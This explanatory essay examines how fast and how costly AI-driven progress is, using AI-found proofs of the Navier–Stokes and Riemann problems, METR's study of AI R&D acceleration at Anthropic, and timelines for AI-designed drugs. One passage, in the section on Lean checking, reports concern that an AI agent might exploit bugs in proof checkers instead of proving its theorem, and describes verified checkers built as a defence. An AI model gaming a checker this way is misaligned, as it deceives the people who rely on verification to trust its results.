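If every attempt cost the same, each success took about 32 hours of computing and cost between $1,000 and $11,000, counting the failed attempts. A failed attempt may have cost more than a successful one if the model ran until it reached a time limit, or less if it stopped early. OpenAI classed only 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved, which raises the number of attempts per solution to about 17. All 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, perhaps no more than Navier–Stokes alone.

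Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Only 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45 percent, so such rates probably depend heavily on which problems a company chooses and how long it lets the model work on each.

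Google DeepMind ran a similar test in May. According to a reader's comment on the newsletter Understanding AI, the company tried nearly every open Erdős problem that someone had already written in a formal language, along with formalized conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Its system proved or refuted 5 to 10 percent of them. If each attempt cost the same, each success cost as much as 10 to 20 attempts, which is similar to OpenAI's rate. Few open problems have been formalized, so DeepMind's sample may not be typical of mathematics.

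### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed the most famous of the prize problems in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, between 0 and 1. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the zeros in this strip lie on its centre line, at ½.

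In August 2026, an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a related result. The result raised the share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros proven to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model tried 650 ideas without success before coordinating about 60 other agents, and produced 31 million tokens in all. That many tokens would cost about 1,600 dollars at Astra's price.

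Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that a proof was no closer than it had been a week earlier.

The October release included a stronger result, which ruled out zeros in the outer eighth of the strip on each side. Leech and colleagues note that it did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and they infer that it took far more than three hours of computing.

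On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, a related family of functions. He published it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, because the written versions were more than 250,000 pages long.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much computing the proof took. Grey Enlightenment (2026) complains in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* that Alpöge has not disclosed it. The length of the code gives a rough minimum. At ten tokens a line, writing the 17 million lines once would take 170 million tokens, or about $8,500 at Astra's price. The search for the argument probably cost far more. The price per token may also have been different, since Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, attributes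 the proof to patient prompting of an unreleased model.

More is known about how long the work took. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge's own timeline starts on October 6, with an idea in OpenAI's release, and ends on November 16, just under six weeks later. The total is longer if earlier work is counted. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a *Quanta* report that describes months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude.

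The work also drew on Alpöge's expertise. Since he was a student, he had been learning mathematics that might help with the problem. He says that he led Claude to the right setting by combining two ideas from a simpler case, and that Claude then went far beyond him. An amateur with the same computing budget might not have found that setting.

The proof came much sooner than most people expected. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050. A week before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast was 2035.

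### Minutes to check, perhaps years to understand

Reading 250,000 pages at ten minutes each would take a mathematician about 20 years of full-time work. Computers checked the Lean version in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what volunteers had to establish. They confirmed that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles without errors, that it proves this exact statement, and that independently written checking programs accept every step.

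Compiling the original files took 21 hours on a powerful rented server, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese news report. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that the logical check afterwards took three and a quarter minutes with the fastest checker, running 64 processes in parallel, and about 28 minutes with another.

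Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, written without AI, was announced on the same day. Another mathematician had been reading it for months, but within about eight hours of the draft becoming public, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

Checking is this easy only because people have worked to make it so. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a carefully vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The checkers also had to be reliable. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and that some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving its theorem. Breitner had not seen any agent do this without being asked, but had just built a checker that comes with a proof that it is correct. Volunteers used it to check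 the Riemann proof.

Writing the Lean version of a proof also takes time, and can take longer than checking it. For Navier–Stokes, writing and verifying the Lean version took about a sixth of the total time. Anthropic reports that Claude took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although mathematicians had understood a proof since the 1990s. Claude wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. A group of mathematicians had been working towards the same goal since 2024.

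A valid Lean proof does not guarantee that the written proof accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue, in a paper Torres summarizes, that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written one. The theorem is still true if its Lean statement is right, but anyone who wants to learn the method from the written proof has to check it separately.

Nobody yet fully understands the Riemann proof. Aaronson expects extracting its ideas to take years. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a 265-page draft guide. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, but that inequality depends on thirteen further assumptions that the guide does not prove.

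AI can also shorten such a proof. Volunteers shortened the original by only about 8 percent by deleting unused code. On November 25, five days after the release, Claude and a team at Anthropic published a rewritten version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Jay estimates that a written version would fill fewer than 1,300 pages. That is still very long, but specialists could read it.

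How much the remaining delay matters depends on what people want from a proof. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books on what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and they can rely on many of those consequences now. To use the new methods on other problems, someone has to understand them. Suppose that people would otherwise have had a readable proof in 2050, and that they will need five years to digest this one. They would then understand a proof about five times sooner, although the proof itself arrived in weeks. But progress does not always have to wait for people, because AI models can also build on a result. Alpöge and Claude went from an idea in the October release to a full proof in six weeks.

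### Laborious and fast

The table compares the known costs. The figures for the August result and Euler are based on Astra's public price, and the Euler token count is the estimate above.

| Result | Output tokens | Rough cost in dollars | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average October result, without failures | 1 to 20 million | 100 to 1,000 | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
| August result on zeta zeros | 31 million | 1,600 | Not published |
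| Euler | 740 million | 37,000 | 50 hours |
| Navier–Stokes | 130 billion | Several million | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | Not published | Not published | Six weeks to several months |

Kelly could fairly cite these records as support for the cost claim. The models tried hundreds of ideas that failed, and they gave up on most of the problems in the October release. The hardest problems took thousands of times more computing than ordinary ones.

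They are also the strongest evidence so far against the pace claim, at least in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes question had been open for about 90 years, and the agents answered it in less than four days. Several million dollars, though a large sum for a mathematics department, would employ only about 30 mathematicians for a year at $150,000 each, and few people would have expected them to settle the question in that time.

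Comparing 90 years with four days exaggerates the gain, though, because human progress had recently sped up. In 2013, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found strong evidence that a fluid without viscosity could break down inside a cylinder. In a 2021 dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a way to build a breakdown from an infinite sequence of smooth flows, and by 2023 he and Diego Córdoba had used it for the Euler equations with an outside force. The remaining step was to make that force smooth enough for the prize problem.

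Specialists might have managed this within a few years. If they had needed three years, the run, including the Lean work, was about 250 times as fast as they would have been. For it to have been less than ten times as fast, they would have had to finish within about six weeks. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been working on closely related problems for most of a year, with help from several AI models, and progress was slow until August. On November 20 they announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, but because they used AI, we can't tell from their work how long people would have taken alone.

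OpenAI's researchers also benefited from the rumour, which turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It was partly wrong, because the two had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. But it suggested that the prize problems were within reach, which made a large search look worth paying for. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. OpenAI maintains that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. If that happened, the price of the run leaves out some of the work behind the proof.

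The records are less clear about what greater intelligence contributed. OpenAI's internal model was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, but the company also gave it 10,000 agents and a promising direction. To separate these effects, OpenAI could give an older model the same number of tokens and the same hints, and see whether it finds a proof.

### Why other fields may be slower

The AI systems also relied on a great deal of work that others had already done. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, quoted in *Quanta*. Volunteers who examined the original code found that the final argument took up only 6.6 percent of it. The rest built the tools for that argument, many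 of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

Mathematical knowledge is unusually easy for a language model to use, because a paper contains the full argument and a correct theorem stays true wherever someone applies it. Mathematicians had already collected most of what the AI systems needed, so these proofs are weak evidence about fields such as cell biology, where people still have to gather many of the facts.

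Failed ideas are also much cheaper in mathematics. The model behind the August result discarded 650 of them for a small part of $1,600. Testing each one in its own two-week cell culture, one after another, would have taken 25 years. A ten-to-one failure rate is a serious problem for a company that has to test drugs in patients, though it would be a minor expense for one that can check proofs by computer.

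Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including making better AI. Williams thinks this ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Both could be partly right, because fields differ in how much time and money it takes to test an answer.

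## How much faster AI research has become inside the companies

AI researchers, like mathematicians, can test most of their ideas on a computer, although training a model usually takes longer than checking a proof. In 2026, Anthropic published several figures on how much of this work its model Claude does, and it let an outside group examine its records.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reported that Claude wrote about 80 percent of the company's code and that code per engineer had grown eightfold. In an October securities filing, the company reported that Claude had written over 90 percent of its code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) adds that engineers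 increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

Investors can sue a company over false statements in such a filing, so the counts are probably accurate. But Claude's share of the code doesn't show how fast the work goes. An engineer could have Claude write all of the code and still save no time, if correcting it takes as long as writing it would have.

The 45-fold figure measures the amount of code written, and AI models often write far more code than a task needs. For example, the Lean code for Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shrank by more than 99 percent within days of its release. If the June and October figures use the same baseline, code per engineer grew more than fivefold within a few months. No published measure of AI progress sped up nearly that much.

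Another estimate comes closer to measuring research itself. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and they may not be neutral judges of Claude's contribution. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Benjamin Todd, who extends this trend and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. His forecast rests on only a few months of data, and AI may have taken over the easiest projects first.

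Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are weak evidence. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic employees have informally reported that the company's internal models speed up their work about twelvefold. But in METR's first trial with programmers, participants thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) also reviewed an Anthropic staff survey from earlier in the year and found that it revealed little about the risk from automated research. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

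### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund METR and that it accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free tokens.

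METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

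The interval covers only part of the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how the data are analysed. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1, almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

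Outsiders cannot test some of the models behind the estimate. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept the same pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. Those scores also surprised some experts, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

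METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that it found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers told METR they had seen only "signs of life" in that direction.

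Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative because, it said, the details could speed up other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, it also includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR could state its main conclusions freely, so readers have an informed outside judgement but little of the evidence for it.

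An earlier Anthropic report shows why the outside view was useful. The company's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI has doubled the rate of progress. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the claim was less certain in the private version. The central estimate there was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

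### Why 45 times the code gave only twice the progress

Amdahl's law offers a simple way to compare the code figure with METR's estimate. Suppose that coding once made up a share $p$ of AI research, that it now goes 45 times as fast, and that nothing else has changed. If the whole goes twice as fast, then

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/45} = 2$$

which gives a $p$ of 0.51. Coding would have been about half of the original work. The table shows how this share changes with the overall speed-up, over the range that METR considers plausible, and with the true gain in coding speed.

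| Overall speed-up | Share if coding is 45 times as fast | Share if coding is 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 24 percent | 29 percent |
| 2 | 51 percent | 63 percent |
| 3 | 68 percent | 83 percent |

If coding was half of the work and already takes almost no time, making it infinitely fast would raise the overall speed-up only from 2 to 2.05. To reach a speed-up of 4, the other half would also have to go about twice as fast. That half includes choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results.

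This reading is rough, mainly because writing more code isn't the same as coding faster. A project that needs the same amount of code but takes half the time produces twice as much code a day, not 45 times as much. If both published figures are right and Anthropic has at least as many engineers as before, each step of progress now comes with at least 22 times as much code. Engineers may be trying many more ideas, building tools they would once have done without, or accepting longer programs.

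Thomas Kwa of METR makes a similar argument about the earlier eightfold figure. If work other than coding were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could increase the amount of useful code only up to a limit. If the other work took half of the time, the most it could do is double. An eightfold gain therefore means that the other work sped up too, or that engineers now write code they would not have bothered with before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

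The figures also cover different periods. The code figure compares the third quarter of 2026 with 2024, while METR compares the year since October 2025 with the nineteen months before it. Programmers were already using AI during much of those nineteen months, so METR's comparison may miss some of AI's total effect.

Cotra estimates a much larger speed-up for the researchers themselves. A model's ability depends on training compute and software quality, and METR found that training compute did not cause the acceleration, so better software must account for all of the extra progress. If software used to supply between half and two thirds of progress, it must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall rate to double. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

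Better software in turn takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, so that

$$\text{software progress} = \sqrt{\text{researchers' work} \times \text{compute for experiments}}$$

If compute stays the same, researchers must do four to nine times as much work for software to improve two to three times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much work. Cotra compares this increase to letting every researcher live through ten days for each calendar day, which would help more than hiring nine colleagues for each of them.

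Cotra's estimate is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report, but the agreement isn't strong evidence, because people judge their own speed badly and the estimate depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments. At an elasticity of 0.5, the equal-weight formula implies that faster researchers alone could at most double the pace of software improvement, which is less than the 2.5-fold increase. If METR's figures are right and compute for experiments did stay on its earlier path, the elasticity must be higher than 0.5.

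Cotra then argues that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require the conditions for a software intelligence explosion, and one year of faster progress cannot show that those conditions hold. A doubling is also still compatible with the pace claim, although the systems that produced it are far from superintelligent.

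### How much of the gain came from compute

Compute for experiments probably grew faster than its earlier trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute to test their ideas. METR's finding that training compute was not the cause of the acceleration does not rule this out, because running experiments is a different use of compute from training the final models.

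Tadepalli starts from a formula of Greenblatt's, in which software progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is researchers' work and $C$ is compute for research. If AI triples $L$ and the company triples $C$ to match, progress also triples. If the company had left $C$ alone, AI would have had to multiply researchers' work by more than seven to achieve the same. Under this formula, AI deserves 55 percent of the credit for a matched increase and compute deserves 45 percent. Applied to the 80 percent of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, this leaves AI with 44 percent of the total.

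If the extra chips were useful only because AI had supplied more ideas to test, one could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain. But if the gain still needed more chips, it may fade when the supply of chips stops growing, even if the models keep improving.

The argument also assumes that Anthropic could easily get the extra compute, but the company's finances suggest that compute was expensive. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) describes a November filing that reported a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, which the company blamed mainly on costly short-term computing contracts. When compute costs more, a company buys less of it for each researcher, so AI deserves a larger share of the credit for any speed-up.

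The same filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at Anthropic's rate that quarter, when it took in $17 billion. The commitments are strong evidence for the cost claim, since they show that the company does not expect better models to make chips unnecessary. They are weaker evidence that compute holds research back, because much of the hardware will serve customers. Some will also run the AI systems that do research, so part of the spending pays for the thinking itself.

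Chinese companies are a useful comparison because they have less compute. Epoch AI, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work. The limit is manufacturing, and a company cannot quickly make up for a shortage of factories by writing better software.

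Many Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, so a fourteenfold gap between two sites does not mean that Chinese companies have one fourteenth of the compute for research. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The Business Times reported this in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources. Moonshot would still have its researchers, methods and AI models, so its forecast implies that thinking cannot soon make up for the missing chips.

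How strongly this supports a compute bottleneck depends on how much compute Moonshot would lose, which nobody has published. In the equal-weight formula, a company's progress halves when its compute falls to a third if the elasticity is 0.5, to a quarter if it is 1, and to about a sixth if it is 2. Moonshot's forecast may also have been based mostly on the time needed to train a large model, not on experiments, and a release that takes twice as long could bring a larger improvement. The company's release dates over the next two years will be better evidence than its forecast.

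### What researchers expected a year earlier

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers in the field what might limit AI that does AI research. They invited 182 and interviewed 25 for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

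Participants discussed possible limits in sixteen of the interviews. Eleven named compute, and five named data quality or quantity. Some saw the compute shortage as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. One company researcher could see no limit "other than maybe data", and thought data would determine how far self-improvement could go.

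Fifteen participants distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected that having ideas would be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was judging ideas, because a model can easily produce a thousand but must then find the few good ones. Another company researcher expected human time, then a major limit, to stop mattering once models could reliably evaluate their own answers.

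These counts cannot show how common each view is among AI researchers. Most of the people invited did not take part, and ten of the participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. Field alone developed the categories for sorting what people said, and Claude classified their positions on several questions. The count of eleven may also understate concern about compute, because the prepared questions did not ask about it directly and some participants may not have mentioned it.

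The interviews took place just before the year of faster progress that METR measured. Most participants expected AI to take over coding first and research gradually afterwards, and the later figures fit this well. Claude now writes nearly all of Anthropic's code but led only about a quarter of the research, and people still have to help with the most important parts of training.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The acceleration since then supports the company researchers' view, but only slightly. One would expect research speed to double with people still in charge both early in an intelligence explosion and if AI had sped up coding and was about to run into slower work.

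The eleven participants and METR seem to disagree about compute, since METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. Both could be right if Anthropic keeps buying enough chips, because METR assessed one company that planned to spend heavily, while the participants discussed the path to fully automated research. METR's public figures do not test the concern about data.

Anthropic could do much to settle the disagreement by publishing how much compute it gave to experiments each month. If the speed-up came before the extra compute, better thinking probably started it. If the speed-up came only after the extra compute and faded whenever the supply of chips stopped growing, the participants who worried about compute would have the stronger case.

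## Medicine, laboratories, robots and the wider economy

An AI company can run more experiments by buying more chips, but a drug company has to find patients, treat them and wait for the results. Kelly therefore used medicine to argue that experiments set the pace of discovery. Several drugs that AI helped to design have now gone far enough in human trials to test his argument.

### One drug from 2019 to 2030

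In July 2026, the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine began the last stage of trials for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease gradually scars the lungs, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. According to *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026), rentosertib was the first drug with both an AI-identified target and an AI-generated structure to reach that stage.

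*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company found the drug. Its software ranked possible targets using data from patients' lung tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers and grant applications. The top-ranked target was TNIK, an enzyme nobody had studied as a target for this disease. A second program designed molecules to block it. The first ones bound TNIK strongly but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the chemists had to improve them. Choosing the target and finding a molecule good enough for formal safety tests took about 18 months.

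The table shows the whole path. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* puts the start of human trials about 30 months after the choice of target. Springer Nature Communities gives the dates of the second trial. The dates from September 2026 onwards are the company's plans, which Proffitt (2026) reports in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*.

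| Step | Dates | Length | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | End of 2019 to mid-2021 | 18 months | Computing, chemistry and laboratory tests |
| Preparing for human trials | Mid-2021 to 2022 | About 12 months | Safety tests and paperwork |
| Phase I, safety in healthy people | From 2022 | Under a year | Small, short trials |
| Phase IIa, 71 patients | April 2023 to August 2024 | 16 months | Mostly finding patients |
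| Gap between trials | August 2024 to July 2026 | 23 months | Analysis and preparation |
| Phase III, enrolling 320 patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 months | Finding patients |
| Treating the last patient | November 2028 to November 2029 | 12 months | Waiting for the disease to progress |
| Results, application and review | November 2029 to September 2030 | 10 months | Analysis and regulators |

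If everything goes to plan, the project will have taken nearly eleven years. The early work took 18 months, and Insilico Medicine (2026) gives 2.5 to 4 years as the usual time for it, so AI may have saved 1 to 2.5 years. That makes the whole project only 9 to 23 percent faster. Even if the early work had taken no time, approval would still come in 2029.

The human trials will take between eight and nine years, which is normal. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 8.3 years for drugs that American regulators approved between 2010 and 2020. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that after the laboratory stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

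Nobody knows yet whether rentosertib works. In a phase IIa trial, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. That is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients, split among four groups of about 18.

### Biology, capacity and rules

Waiting for patients' lungs to respond to the drug takes about 1.2 years, roughly a seventh of the time from first human trial to approval. Patients take the drug for 12 weeks in phase IIa and 52 weeks in phase III. Most of the remaining time goes on organizing trials and recruiting participants.

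The phase III trial will use 47 hospitals and clinics in China, and its schedule assumes that each enrols about one patient every four months. Ren and colleagues cite an American rate of 6.8 new cases per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, China would have about 95,000 new cases a year, and the trial needs about 150 of them, or one in 600. Many patients wouldn't qualify and some would refuse, but the main limit on enrolment is a shortage of doctors, clinics and money for running trials.

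Hospitals can enrol patients much faster when they treat a trial as urgent. In 2020, Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled more than 11,000 Covid patients in under three months and found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. It helped greatly that hospitals were full of suitable patients and that the main result took only 28 days to observe. Still, the trial shows that enrolment time depends heavily on how a health system organizes its trials.

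A better drug also needs fewer patients. For a typical trial that compares two groups, the number needed in each is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the average benefit and $\sigma$ measures how much patients vary. If a drug works twice as well, a quarter as many patients are enough to show it. Rentosertib's trial would then need 80 patients instead of 320, and at the planned rate it could enrol them in six and a half months instead of 26. More accurate measurements would help in the same way, because they reduce $\sigma$. This is one way in which better thinking at the start of a project could save years at the end.

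Small trials can miss rare side effects, however. If half of the 80 patients took the drug, a harm that affects one person in a hundred would have a 67 percent chance of not appearing. With 160 people taking the drug, that chance falls to 20 percent. Regulators therefore have good reason to ask for larger trials than the formula requires.

Rules add some time directly. Insilico allows three months to prepare its application and six for the review. Brown and colleagues found that drugs not approved in the first round of review took about 1.8 years longer overall. Companies care so much about such delays that they have paid 100 million dollars or more for a voucher, issued by American regulators, that shortens a review by about four months.

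Rules also determine how long researchers have to wait for biological results. Regulators sometimes approve a drug because of an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Drugs that received this accelerated approval spent about three years less in trials, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.5 years. The rule may not account for the whole difference, because regulators tend to grant accelerated approval to drugs with impressive early results.

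Smith, Hart and colleagues report in *Accelerating Drug Development* that the lung cancer drug sotorasib went from its first human trial to approval in about 2.8 years. Its maker, Amgen, chose patients whose tumours had one particular mutation in a gene called KRAS, and expanded the first trial as soon as tumours began to shrink. But researchers had known since the early 1980s that KRAS mutations drive cancer. It took them until 2013 to find a pocket where a drug could attach to the protein produced by this mutation, so the missing idea delayed the drug far longer than the trials did.

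Experience can speed up trials too. Vertex, a company that specializes in cystic fibrosis, spent more than 2,000 days in trials on each of its first three drugs for the disease. The fourth took 1,043 days, even without accelerated approval. By then Vertex knew the patients, the measurements and what regulators wanted.

For now, the industry as a whole is not getting faster. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) cites figures from IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells health data. The typical time in clinical development was 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to those figures. IQVIA (2026) adds that enrolment for a typical trial took more than 16 months in 2025, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that gaps between trials had grown by three months. Many of these trials began before today's AI tools existed, so the figures are better evidence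 of the delays AI will have to overcome than of what it can do.

### AI-designed drugs in 2026

IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials, 60 of which had completed phase I. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, in which 80 to 90 percent passed phase I, compared with about half of drugs historically. Their success rate in phase II was about 40 percent, the same as usual.

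More recent figures show the same pattern. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that AI-enabled drugs from small companies passed phase I 75 percent of the time, well above the rate for similar drugs developed without AI, but did no better in phase II. Too few have been through phase III to judge how they perform there.

The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a likely explanation. Phase I mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and how the body processes it, and AI has become good at designing molecules that do well in these tests. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and success there depends on how well researchers understand the disease.

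Insilico's test of its own target-finding software has a related weakness. It trained the software on data from before a certain date and checked whether the software could predict which targets drug companies later took up. But those companies often choose targets that fail, so predicting their choices is different from finding targets that work.

If 85 percent of drugs pass phase I and 40 percent of those pass phase II, 34 percent pass both, compared with 20 percent historically. A company would need to start trials of about three drugs, instead of five, to get one through phase II. This would save money and give patients more drugs, but it wouldn't make any single drug arrive sooner.

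Some AI-designed drugs have already failed. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, Recursion reported limited benefits from the drug REC-994, and Exscientia stopped work on a cancer drug after a competitor's data suggested that similar drugs had little effect. A smarter chemist could not have saved Exscientia's drug if its target was wrong.

The first approval may come soon. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that American regulators will decide by mid-March 2027 on zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. The companies behind the molecule designed it with physics simulations and machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. In a direct comparison, it completely cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients, against 14 percent for an older drug with the same target. The researchers could measure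 this difference after 16 weeks, less than a third of the time that each patient in rentosertib's trial must be followed.

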